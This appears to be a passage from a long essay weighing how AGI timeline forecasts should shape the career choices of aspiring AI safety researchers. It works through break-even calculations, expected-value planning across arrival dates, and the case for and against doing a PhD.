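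Lawsen suspected that the best number had changed less than Cook believed. Lawsen's bigger objection was that it usually isn't sensible to allocate talent by deciding centrally what fraction of a community should do each thing.

Individuals can apply Cook's point without a central planner by comparing the gain they expect from training with the break-even boost. For a six-year delay, that boost is about 1.3 times on the panel's forecast and 1.8 times on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, counting working years and ignoring any useful work during training. Training is therefore worth the delay under both forecasts for someone who would become three times as effective, and under neither for someone who would gain 10%. The choice depends on the forecast for someone whose expected boost is between those two figures, such as 1.5 times.

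So Lawsen could be right that fit settles most individual cases, and Cook could also be right that shorter timelines should reduce the number of people who train. The size of that reduction depends on how many people are near the bar, and nobody has counted them.

Todd took a position between the two, and thought that moving a median from 25 years to 20 would barely change how much someone should invest in career capital, but that the right amount could be quite sensitive to the chance of AI arriving within ten years. The formula supports this, since the break-even boost rises slowly while most of a career's value still falls after training, and very quickly once that is no longer true.

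## Should people plan for the likeliest date or the one where they can help most?

The break-even formula depends on how much of a career's value comes after training, which is simplest to estimate by counting working years. But a year of work may achieve more or less if AI arrives in 2029 than if it arrives in 2045, depending on who does the work. So people in AI safety argue about which arrival date to plan for as well as which is most likely. Some want almost everyone to plan for an early date because few people are ready for one. Others think a beginner could do almost nothing if AI arrives early and should plan for a later date.

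Both sides rightly think that the most likely date doesn't settle the matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will arrive before she can do anything useful, and a 40% chance that it will arrive when she could do a lot. Planning for the more likely case would be pointless. She should compare plans by their expected value, which means estimating what each would achieve under each date, multiplying by the chance of that date, and adding up the results. This is hard because she has to guess most of the numbers.

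### Kidd's exercise

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS fellowship, described a quick way to do this in 2023, in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. (The "argmax" is the option with the highest score, and the squiggle means "roughly".) Kidd had noticed newcomers adopting short timelines and dropping everything for research that might pay off quickly, though many of them lacked the experience to make much difference in that time. He suggested that they do the following:

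1. Write down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write a plan for each of those years, as if AGI were certain to arrive then.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe.
4. Weight each estimate by the likelihood of its year, and work towards the plan with the highest score.

Kidd based this on a few hours of thought and wrote it up in half an hour. He advised people to blend their plans if they disliked risk, to revisit them often, and to beware of adjusting their probabilities to justify a plan they already liked. Ord similarly warned in his interview with Wiblin that broad uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient timeline.

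In 2023, Kidd's dates were about four, nine and 19 years away. The graduate choosing between a job and a PhD would get roughly the same spread today from 2030, 2035 and 2045. But if she follows the steps literally, she will score each plan only for the year she designed it for and leave out how much good it would do under the other dates, which may be none. The table uses invented scores to show how much this omission can matter.

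| Plan | AGI in 2030 (40% likely) | AGI in 2035 (30%) | AGI in 2045 (30%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5.1 |
| Do the PhD | 0 | 5 | 11 | 4.8 |

The job scores slightly higher than the PhD when she counts every box, because it would also have done a lot of good by 2045. If she scored the job only for 2030 and the PhD only for 2045, the job would get 40% of 3, or 1.2, and the PhD would get 30% of 11, or 3.3. The PhD would then look almost three times as good.

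Several readers objected. One thought that people overestimate how long they need to train, since a few newcomers had made useful contributions within a year and several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. The reader admitted that the newcomers who started quickly generally had a background in machine learning or AI. Another thought that would-be researchers drastically underestimate what they could do if AI came soon, especially outside research, in governance or outreach. If these readers are right, the 2030 scores for the job and any other quick plan are too low. But these were impressions, and the employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted people who need hardly any supervision, so beginners may find it harder to be useful quickly than they did in 2023. The objection is strongest for someone who, like the graduate, already has an offer.

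A reader whose forecast was mostly under five years asked why Kidd hadn't used 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd replied that his years were a good default spread given opinion in the field, and that anyone could choose others. But the choice of years can decide the result. If the graduate picked 2028, 2029 and 2031, a five-year PhD would finish too late for all three, and she would have rejected it before scoring anything, whereas it would finish in time for 2035, 2045 and 2060.

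One remedy is to use the three years by which a forecast gives a one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths chance that advanced AI will have arrived. Each year then represents a third of the probability. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, those years would be about 2028, 2030 and some time in the 2040s.

The objection about evidence is more basic. The plan someone follows affects how much she learns about her abilities and AI progress, and therefore how good her next estimates will be. But if she writes each plan as though she were certain of the date, she has no reason to value learning more about the date. One reader concluded that frequently revisiting a plan isn't enough if the plan produces little new evidence.

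Suppose someone thinks she is equally likely to be an excellent researcher, worth 10, or a poor one, worth 1, and that she could instead do policy work worth 4. Committing to research is worth 5.5 on average. If she first spends a tenth of her career testing whether she is good at research, and then picks the better path, she gets nine-tenths of the average of 10 and 4, which is 6.3, so the trial is worthwhile even though it produces only information.

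It's harder to say how long to explore. A reader whose median forecast for advanced AI was 15 years away tried a rule from the mathematics of choosing among candidates who appear one at a time, which is to spend about the first 37% of the time looking and then commit. That gave the reader five or six years to explore. But only about three years were left if the reader's earlier software job counted as exploring, and less than one if the computer science degree counted too. The rule doesn't specify when exploring begins, so it doesn't help much with careers.

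One reader imagined someone who could do eight times as much good if AI came late but thought early arrival seven times as likely. By Kidd's method, this person should plan for late arrival, which scores 8 against 7 for early arrival. The reader worried that working for years on a future you don't expect would be demoralising enough to be counterproductive. That seems like a good reason to ignore such a small difference, especially as nobody can estimate these scores to within 14%.

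### When one invented number decides the answer

A first-year university student did a similar calculation in 2026, in *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*. The student compared sprinting (learning machine learning full-time and entering technical research as fast as possible) with investing (staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow).

The sprint produces 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, because by then the sprinter would have used up time and money without building deep foundations. Investing produces nothing if timelines are short and 50 units if they are medium. With even odds, the sprint averages 3.5 units and investing averages 25.

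Even at an 80% chance of short timelines, investing wins by 10 to 4.4. If p is the chance of short timelines, the two are equal when

5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)

which gives p = 48/53, or about 91%. The student comments that 91% confidence in anything this uncertain "should be pretty concerning", which makes investing look like the safe choice for anyone with a reasonable forecast.

But the 91% threshold depends almost entirely on the 50, and the student acknowledges that the numbers are made up. Replacing the 50 with M gives a threshold of (M − 2)/(M + 3).

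| Payoff from investing if timelines are medium | Chance of short timelines above which the sprint wins |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 5 | 38% |

In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts before 2028. If "short" means that, a payoff between about 5 and 11 puts the threshold inside their range, and the student's choice would depend on where in the range the true probability lies.

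The 50 also looks too high. Compared with the sprint's 2, it implies that investing makes the student 25 times as effective if timelines are medium, which a degree alone is very unlikely to do. Todd guessed in the 80,000 Hours interview that someone who had spent ten years rising to an influential government position could help perhaps 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate, but a first-year student would need well over a decade to get there. Starting a student group or a new field could multiply the student's impact that much, as with Ord's long projects, though most attempts don't.

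The value of 2 for sprinting under medium timelines also looks too low. Someone who sprinted into research and then found that AI was still several years off would have learned a lot on the job, so it's odd that the extra time makes the sprint less valuable. If sprinting produced 5 in both cases, and investing produced 10 under medium timelines and 0 under short ones, investing would be the better choice only if the chance of short timelines were below 50%.

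The student thinks most skills are learnable and that career advisers sometimes overrate personal fit. A reader who works with analytical people outside AI replied that the people they had seen make a real impact were drawn to their field and hadn't chosen it by calculation. Someone who dislikes studying the foundations of a field probably won't get the full benefit, which gives the student another reason to use a lower number for a route she is choosing only because the calculation favours it.

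### Todd's scenarios and the best year to aim for

In his May 2026 interviews, Todd described three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a few years, as they predict. This compresses perhaps five years of progress into one or less and produces AGI in about 2028 to 2030. In the middle scenario, growth in computing power slows and automated research arrives in the early 2030s. Progress might then depend on building many more chips, so very powerful AI could take until the end of that decade. In the slowest, progress plateaus for several decades, which Todd called increasingly unlikely in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*.

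Todd described two opposing views. One is that people should act as if the fastest scenario is happening, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter most. The other is that a new student should gamble on the middle scenario, because she will be so much more capable by then that the extra impact outweighs the risk of being too late. Todd averaged the two and concluded that people should plan for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. A person's ability rises over time while her leverage falls, and he told 80,000 Hours that the best year is where the two curves cross.

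A person's impact is her ability multiplied by her leverage, so it peaks when ability's percentage growth equals leverage's percentage decline. If her ability grows by 15% a year while her leverage falls by 10%, waiting increases her impact. Once her ability grows by only 5% a year, waiting reduces it. The point where ability and leverage cross isn't a reliable guide to timing, because the two have different units and changing the scale of either would move it.

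For example, suppose the graduate's ability starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year, while her leverage starts at 1 and falls by 10% each year.

| Years from now | Ability | Leverage | Ability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.59 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.43 | 3.87 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.39 | 3.87 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.28 | 3.67 |

Her impact peaks eight to nine years from now, when her ability grows by about 11% that year, just enough to offset a 10% fall in leverage. Scoring her starting leverage differently would change when the ability and leverage curves cross, but not when her impact peaks. The curves cross immediately here because both start at 1. They would cross in about five years if leverage started at 10, and in about eight if it started at 20.

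How fast leverage falls makes a big difference. If it fell by 20% a year, her impact would peak after only three or four years. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor write in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If each person's leverage shrinks in proportion to that growth, it falls by about 9–20% a year, so both examples are plausible.

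She also has to include the probability that AI arrives in each year. After the most likely year, that probability falls too, so her ability has to grow fast enough to offset both declines, and the best date to aim for is therefore earlier. Even the best single date summarizes a wide forecast poorly, so to choose between the job and the PhD, she should add up the product over all the dates for each path. The path with the higher peak could still have the lower total.

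Todd's practical advice still mostly holds after the correction. He told 80,000 Hours that younger people should generally focus on slightly more medium-term scenarios, while established people can focus on short-term ones. An established person's ability might be growing by only a few percent a year, so she is probably at or past her peak.

Todd made a related point to The Cognitive Revolution, that people should set their career-planning horizon by when they can have the most impact, which is probably in the years just before and after AGI arrives, rather than by the AGI date itself. He suggested that everyone plan over at least five or ten years.

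Todd added that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive would be worthwhile even over five years. By the same arithmetic as the 30% rule, the person would need a 25% gain if the five years include the training. But Todd also thinks many people can gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy, and his conclusion holds for those who gain more than 25%.

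### Levin's master's degree

Trevor Levin's essay in Multiplier gives a worked example of how leverage can reverse a decision. A person is choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference because the rest of her CV would matter more. Levin assumes that she has no impact while studying and that her impact per year is otherwise constant.

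If she plans around a single median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, she gets seven years of work without the degree. With the degree, she gets five years at 1.4 times the impact, equivalent to seven years without it, so the two options are equal. When Levin spreads the forecast over several presidential terms, getting the degree is slightly better.

Levin then asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some come before any given milestone and some after, so people can still help once it has passed. Greenblatt, whose forecasts Levin mostly adopts, put about 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This distribution is centered noticeably later than his median forecast for automated AI research, which is March 2031.

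If she studies, she gives up the 15% that falls before 2029. The degree helps her with the 25% and the 20%, or 45% in total, and has no effect on the last 40%. To make up for the lost 15 points, it must boost that 45% by at least 15/45, or 33%. Her boost is 40%, which gains her 18 points. Over her whole career, she comes out slightly ahead with the degree, at 103 points against 100 without it.

Levin then accounts for leverage by giving work before 2029 three times the weight of work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third of the weight. The years she spends studying are now worth 45 points instead of 15. The degree would have to give her a 100% boost to break even, and the job scores about 103 points to the degree's 76. The lower weight after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference by then. Levin compares taking the job to arriving at a fire immediately with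 a less powerful hose.

| How she weights the years | Given up in 2027–28 | Improved by the degree | Boost needed | Result with a 40% boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One median date, end of 2033 | 2 years | 5 years | 40% | Tie |
| Importance of decisions | 15 points | 45 points | 33% | Degree wins |
| Importance, with triple weight before 2029 | 45 points | 45 points | 100% | Job wins |

Weighting the early years by anything more than 1.2, rather than tripling them, is enough to reverse the result, because they are then worth more than the 18 points she gains from the degree. On these assumptions, the job is the better choice for anyone who thinks their work before 2029 would achieve at least a quarter more than the same work later.

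The weight of three has a weak basis. Levin got it by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, a large funder in the field. He writes that the numbers could be totally wrong, but that the arguments for a higher ratio seem about as good as those for a lower one.

Some of the other assumptions matter just as much. If she did half a job's worth of useful policy work while studying, through internships and research papers, she would give up only half as much, and the job would need an early weight above 2.4 to win. The threshold would also be 2.4 if, as seems likely, she would be only half as useful in her first two years in an entry-level job as she would be later. If both are true, the threshold rises to 4.8, and the degree wins even with Levin's triple weight. His example shows that the decision is sensitive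 to leverage, but a person would need to know quite a lot about the degree and the job before using it to choose between them.

Levin has taken four years' leave from his own master's and says he probably won't go back. But he doesn't claim that everyone should skip a master's, and he isn't sure the field as a whole needs to shift much towards short timelines.

The graduate's choice involves a much longer delay. If she could start the job in January 2027 but instead does a PhD until the end of 2032, she gives up 40 of Greenblatt's 100 points, before any adjustment for leverage. If the PhD, unlike the master's, helped her for the rest of her career, it would have to make her about 1.7 times as effective to make up for the delay. With Levin's leverage weights, the figure rises to 3.1 times. Doing half a job's worth of research as a student would reduce the 3.1 to about 2.1.

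### Does early arrival make one person matter more?

Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines. In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, he agreed with Ord that the problem is more neglected now. He added that it's easier to aim work at a world that still resembles today's, and that advanced AI is riskier if it arrives early, so there is more risk to reduce. He also expects people to think more clearly about a concrete, nearby problem. In a footnote, he says "most people" perhaps means most of the labour supply weighted by quality, so the advice may not cover most beginners.

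The argument that people can target their work better if AI comes early dates back to at least November 2020, when Kokotajlo posted the question *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*. One reply said that if AI came soon, people in the field would know which projects were likely to build it, and some already worked there. If it came later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it. This is a good reason for an employee of a leading AI company to focus on early arrival, but a much weaker one for a graduate with no contacts there.

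On the other side, Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives reasons to plan for later dates. Many people in AI safety are young and will have far more influence in ten years, and some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain international agreements, can't be rushed. Delaney adds that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules might achieve more under a later government.

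A person's view of the overall danger can favor planning for either an earlier or a later date. If she thinks catastrophe is unlikely, most of the remaining danger probably comes from AI arriving unusually soon, when nobody is ready, so she should work on that. If she thinks catastrophe is very likely, the futures that can still go well are probably the ones with more time, and her work might achieve more in those because she could do little in a nearly hopeless situation.

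MacAskill and Taylor argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They estimate that it would go 30–50% better if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because very early arrival makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. If the two dates were equally likely, someone planning her career should therefore favour the early one only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30–50% more in that case.

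MacAskill and Taylor think it's plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once pass this test. They tentatively suggest that people working on other problems, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, plan for later dates like 2045. The threshold is uncertain, since Forethought labels the work a rough research note, and MacAskill and Taylor admit they could have ranked the dates in the opposite order if they had made the same estimates on a different day.

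The graduate probably doesn't pass. If she took the job in the new year and AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, she would have at most 12 months and would spend much of that time learning the job. She would have a better case for planning around a date like 2030, which would give her time to become useful while the field is still small.

So the dispute is partly about two different quantities. Greenblatt and Levin are mainly describing how much an hour of good work achieves if AI comes early, and they may well be right that it achieves several times more. But how much a person achieves also depends on how good her work would be by then. If an hour of good work before 2029 is worth three times as much, but the graduate would be only a third as productive in those years as later, the two effects cancel out. With that change to the previous calculation, the improvement she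 needs from a PhD falls from 3.1 times to 2.2 times. For an experienced engineer who could do useful safety work next month, an hour of work before 2029 would still be worth three times as much.

Delaney similarly thinks that people in leading AI companies and key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. For the field as a whole, he thinks the arguments for focusing on early dates are slightly stronger, and he suggests acting on the 30th percentile of a forecast, meaning the year by which it gives a 30% chance of arrival. He calls this very simplistic and agrees that in theory people should weigh all the dates.

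The rule doesn't remove the disagreement between forecasters. The 30th percentile is about 2029 on Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, around 2033 on Ord's, and in the mid-2040s for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, though the experts were forecasting a different milestone. Moving from the median to the 30th percentile would make the graduate's planning date a year or two earlier on Kokotajlo's curve and about five years earlier on Ord's. Switching from Kokotajlo's forecast to the experts' would make it about 15 years later.

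A single planning date is more useful for deciding how urgently to work than for choosing a career path. In *A freshman year during the AI midgame*, the writer decided to act as if there were four years before AI progress should substantially change how they spent their time, and three more before AI transformed the world unrecognisably. They compared the first four years to an undergraduate degree, in which each month is about 2% of the total. A person could work with that urgency in either a job or a PhD, and would lose little if the date turned out to be wrong.

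## Should an aspiring safety researcher do a PhD?

A break-even calculation for a PhD requires an estimate of how much more effective the degree makes someone, which nobody has measured. The evidence is mostly arguments from researchers who finished or quit PhDs, plus some data on how long PhDs take and whom employers hire.

People who argue for and against doing a PhD often have different jobs in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to. Supporters mostly recommend a PhD to people who want to become research leads, and don't think research engineers need one.

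### How a PhD is supposed to produce a research lead

Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, made the case for PhDs in an early 2024 essay with Ortega and McGowan, which mainly gives his own opinions. He argues that research leads have to be competent at programming or mathematics, but that their distinctive skill is coming up with research ideas and choosing the best ones, often called "research taste" by researchers.

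Research taste is slow to learn because a researcher usually has to try an idea to find out whether it was good, and that can easily take six months. At that rate, someone working alone would get about ten results in five years. An experienced mentor can immediately sense how promising an idea is, so a student who proposes one every week could get more than 200 judgements in the same time. These judgements are only predictions, so their value depends on how good the mentor is. But the student also hears the reasoning behind them, and Gleave advises her to learn to predict the views of as many good researchers as possible, including postdocs and senior students. Once she often disagrees with her supervisor, she is on her way to becoming a research lead.

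A PhD also gives aspiring safety researchers time to try ambitious work that might fail. Gleave says that students are basically guaranteed funding for three to five years, which is long enough to try two or more ambitious research agendas. He suggests that they work on other people's ideas for the first year or two, with a lot of feedback, and then switch to their own. Supervisors have a reason to help because their students' success reflects well on them. But Gleave says many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental work.

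He thinks the alternatives usually train leads less well. Independent researchers have the freedom but no mentor, and he thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Research contributors often learn to carry out studies faster than PhD students do, but somebody else usually chooses the studies. Safety non-profits also employ many junior researchers who may not be good mentors, which is a risk with the graduate's job offer. Contributors sometimes become leads, though, and according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, the boundary between the two roles is increasingly blurred at some large labs.

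One of Gleave's readers, who had a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, doubted that students get much practice at developing and evaluating research programmes. The reader estimated that students spend less than 1% of their working time on this, which is less than about 100 hours over five years of full-time work. A weekly one-hour meeting about research ideas would take up 2.5% of a 40-hour week, so the reader must have seen students who rarely had such meetings. Gleave's description and the reader's could both be accurate, since supervisors differ widely. A student who wants to become a lead should therefore find out what a supervisor's weekly meetings are about.

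Gleave also qualifies his recommendation, writing that a PhD isn't the best preparation for most roles in AI safety and that someone who wants to be a very strong contributor should join a great engineering team. He estimates that it takes about five years to gain the skills of a lead, so trying to become one looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. Someone who expects it in ten would have about five years left to use those skills. And if today's approaches to safety are more or less sufficient, the field needs people to implement them more than it needs new agendas.

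Becoming a research lead takes five years, with or without a PhD. So an aspiring safety researcher who is confident that AI will transform the world by 2030 should probably try to be a useful contributor rather than look for a faster way to become a lead.

### The case against

Jan Wehner, who started a PhD in Germany and quit, makes the opposite case in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. He is less confident that his argument applies outside Germany, and he recommends Gleave's essay for the reasons to do one. He left because he was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the impact of his work, so he isn't an example of someone quitting because of timelines.

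Wehner has done well since. He became a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to his staff profile there (IAPS's *Jan Wehner*). He also mentors for the MATS fellowship (MATS's *Jan Wehner*). But he published at major machine learning venues during his PhD, which probably helped him get those positions. His career is better evidence that people can leave a PhD early than that they should never start one.

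Wehner first objects that most academic papers have no real-world effect. Academics often don't know which problems matter most to the companies building advanced AI, and they choose topics that will get them publications and grants. People inside a company hear about urgent problems immediately and can implement their own solutions. Wehner then answers his own objection by arguing that fundamental research isn't supposed to have immediate uses, since it provides building blocks for later breakthroughs.

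How much this matters to a PhD student depends on when she expects advanced AI. If it arrives in 2045, her student papers are mostly practice, and it's fine if companies ignore them. If it arrives in 2031, those papers may be most of the research she ever produces. She can reduce the problem by choosing her work differently from her colleagues. *How to do a PhD in AI Safety*, written by a PhD student, recommends having a research agenda distinct from the supervisor's, starting from an important problem instead of a gap in the literature, and working hard to publicize the results. This is good advice, but following it means working against the institution's incentives for several years.

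Academics also have little computing power and poor access to the most advanced models. Companies have become more secretive too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Wehner told a reader that access to computing power was "a medium-sized deal". Academics can test many ideas on smaller models, and they can afford to run frontier models or do small fine-tuning jobs on them. Interpretability, which studies how models work internally, needs less computing power than most research, and so does building benchmarks. But Wehner regularly dropped ideas because he didn't think he had enough computing power, and academics who prove an idea on a small model still need someone with a bigger budget to scale it up.

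This objection gets stronger as timelines get shorter. If advanced AI arrives soon, it will probably be a scaled-up version of today's best systems, and *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* points out that those systems are harder to work on in academia than in industry. Having spent a PhD on small models would be much less of a disadvantage if advanced AI arrives in 20 years, because it may be built on methods nobody uses yet.

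Wehner considers feedback a weakness of the PhD and Gleave considers it a strength, but they compare the PhD with different alternatives. Wehner says that PhD students often work alone, may see their supervisor once a week, and only find out whether a project worked long after finishing it. He compares this with a company, where a manager checks in more often and a team works together. Gleave compares a weekly meeting with independent research, where there might be no meetings at all. Wehner is probably right about most kinds of learning, such as how to write good code or run an experiment. But people don't learn to choose projects from daily check-ins on a project their manager chose. Wehner partly accepts this, because he lists building research taste first among his good reasons to do a PhD.

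The two agree more about mental health. Wehner says PhD students tend to be unhappy, based on his own experience, the people around him and published studies. Gleave calls graduate students' mental health "notoriously bad", though he enjoyed his own PhD. He defends the PhD by arguing that a lot of the misery comes from trying to do original research with little feedback, which a future lead would face anywhere. His impression is that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may be doing just as badly. This defence only applies to people who are set on becoming leads. Gleave says mental health is often better in structured roles, which gives anyone who would be happy as a contributor a reason to take the job. Mental health also belongs in the break-even calculation, since a depressed student will produce less during the PhD and may learn less from it.

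Some people would reject a PhD for this reason alone. One of Gleave's readers said they might do one if they only cared about impact, but they were "fairly committed to not being depressed". Gleave suggests that people who are unsure first try a thesis or a short research assistant job and talk to students at the schools they are considering.

Other readers worried about what students learn. One argued that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, so almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD under a bad supervisor. Gleave agreed that some labs are like this and that people should avoid them, but disagreed that almost any other job would be better. In his experience, people without a PhD or close mentoring often leave out basics that a PhD drills into students, such as confidence intervals or a baseline for comparison. Most of the students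 he has seen with flawed supervisors have also become fine researchers, though he acknowledged that this might be because PhD programmes select capable people.

### How long it takes

Wehner's last objection is that a PhD is a long commitment. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, reports in *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* that people who received computer science doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the programme, or 6.8 years from starting graduate school, which for some includes an earlier master's degree. These figures exclude everyone who quit. If the graduate started an American PhD in autumn 2027 and took the median 5.7 years, she would finish in spring 2033, about half a year later than with a five-year PhD.

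European PhDs can be much shorter than American ones, but the gap narrows if you count a master's degree. According to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, Marius Hobbhahn did his PhD in Tübingen between 2020 and 2023 and then started Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. He had already spent two years on a master's, so his route would take someone with only a bachelor's about five years, which is less than two years shorter than the American median.

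Preparing for a PhD also takes time. 80,000 Hours estimates that applicants to a top-20 machine learning programme probably need something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Getting those may take a year or two as a research assistant. The graduate already has her offer, but many people are choosing between starting work now and finishing a PhD seven or eight years from now.

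In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, an undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 wrote that the earliest they could have a PhD was 2031. That would be fast, as a PhD of median length in the US would take them until early 2034. They were considering dropping out of college, and doubted they could become a top AI researcher anyway.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, goes further and questions whether slow research still makes sense. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025) assumes that a researcher has two to five years left to contribute intellectually. It recommends projects that take less time than AI takes to improve substantially, because otherwise the researcher could wait and do the work faster and better with a newer model. Sohl-Dickstein admits, with a sad face on the slide, that this doesn't favour "slow, independent,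 open-ended exploration".

That is a fair description of a good PhD, so anyone who accepts the argument should worry about doing one. But the argument is about projects, and a PhD can consist of several short ones. A student can also drop a project when a new model makes it pointless. The assumption of two to five years matters more, and that is much shorter than the timelines forecast by Ord or the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

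Lawsen argued, though, that a PhD isn't simply time lost. Linsefors had made the same point in *Should you do a PhD?* (2020), after a physics PhD in France, but noted that the American system is significantly different. 80,000 Hours thinks that, with a good mentor and topic, a student's research could be at least as good as what she would have done in an early job.

### Do employers require one?

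80,000 Hours says that "the vast majority of research leads have PhDs", but gives no figure. Even a very high share wouldn't show that PhDs made them leads. People who get into good programmes would probably have been strong researchers anyway, and many of today's leads started their careers when there were few other ways to learn machine learning research.

There are also well-known exceptions. Wehner points out that the people leading the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, so about half were hired without one. That figure covers far more than safety research and doesn't separate leads from contributors.

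Education requirements vary by role. According to an advert listed by Menlo Ventures, applicants for an alignment science job at Anthropic don't need formal education credentials, though the company asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Anthropic lists a master's or PhD among the qualifications for a job researching model architectures and training methods. Commenters on Gleave's essay said that Google DeepMind had required PhDs for research scientists but not research engineers, and that even this requirement seemed to be loosening. One commenter with no undergraduate degree described publishing papers without much mentoring, then joining OpenAI and getting research mentoring there, but warned others not to generalise from such an unusual case.

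Gleave's readers also disagreed about where future researchers will train. One thought academia was the only system that could produce high-quality researchers in large numbers over the next few years. Another was willing to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. Companies hire people without PhDs and mentor at least some of them, so a PhD is no longer the only way into the field. But Gleave's main concern was whether people who join as contributors learn to set their own agendas, which hiring figures don't measure.

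A PhD might help someone get a job through her references, but this depends largely on who writes them. The employers that MATS Research interviewed rely heavily on references from people they know, but put little value on ordinary academic ones, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A supervisor who is active in AI safety can therefore teach her to choose good problems and later vouch for her, while an equally good supervisor from another part of computer science may only be able to teach her.

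The same employers considered research taste perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to find. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, a good PhD teaches a skill that is worth more than it used to be, at least until AI can create new research directions too.

### Five situations

The table gives the break-even boost for someone six, three or two years from finishing a PhD. It counts working years over a 40-year career, as before, and gives no extra weight to early work. "Half" means that the person does half as much useful work during the PhD as they would in a job.

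| Time until she finishes | Kokotajlo, early 2026: no useful work | Kokotajlo, early 2026: half | Forecasting Research Institute experts: no useful work | Forecasting Research Institute experts: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 80% | 40% | 27% | 13% |
| Three years | 40% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| Two years | 25% | 13% | 8% | 4% |

One of Gleave's readers thought a PhD could plausibly make someone's research three times as good, since the best research is so much better than the average. A gain that large would justify a PhD in every row. But the reader still thought people motivated by extinction risk should do a PhD only if it contributes directly to alignment.

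The case for a PhD is strongest when someone has an offer from a top programme with a supervisor who works on safety. If timelines are long and she wants to become a research lead and would enjoy the work, she should probably take it over almost any junior job. If timelines are short, the PhD still compares better with a job than it might seem, because she would be doing safety research from early on and giving up little. The main exception is when she also has an offer from a good safety team at a leading AI company, where she could study the most advanced models. She should also ask whether the supervisor intends to stay in academia, since one of Gleave's readers reported that many academics willing to supervise safety students are moving to industry.

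If the graduate has been considering this kind of PhD, it looks better on most forecasts than a job among equally junior colleagues. But on the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, she should take the job. The PhD wouldn't begin until autumn 2027, and on that forecast AI could well be better than top experts by the end of that year.

A weaker programme is much harder to justify. Gleave says students surrounded by mediocre researchers learn far less, and that an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. With short timelines, an aspiring researcher should turn down a weaker programme if she has any reasonable safety job. With long timelines, she has time to work for a year or two and apply to better programmes. Gleave thinks starting later could let her skip the stage of working closely under senior students,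 and that she would learn engineering faster in a company. But she may not want to go back to academia. The Anthropic alignment job pays $280,000 to $690,000 a year, and Gleave recommends that people who plan to return keep to a strict budget so that they don't get used to the money.

Many people have no offer other than a PhD place. For them, even short timelines are a weak argument against a PhD, because they wouldn't be giving up a safety job to do it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. That is an average of only about 100 new positions a year, plus openings left by departures, and far more people than that now complete research fellowships each year. Wehner says that mid-to-high-tier PhD programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations.

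Wehner adds that the applicant may take the place of a student with no interest in safety, which gives the field an extra researcher, whereas a safety organisation that rejected her would probably hire someone else who cared about safety. This is a good point, and it applies to stronger programmes too. But she should first check that she has no other options. The 2023 post on PhDs and timelines says that doing a PhD before checking whether you can go straight into the work looks much more clearly like a mistake. She should also compare the PhD with jobs outside safety where she would learn a lot, such as engineering at an AI startup. If timelines are short, she should choose whichever would make her useful sooner, often the engineering job. A decent PhD is usually better if timelines are long and she wants to lead research.

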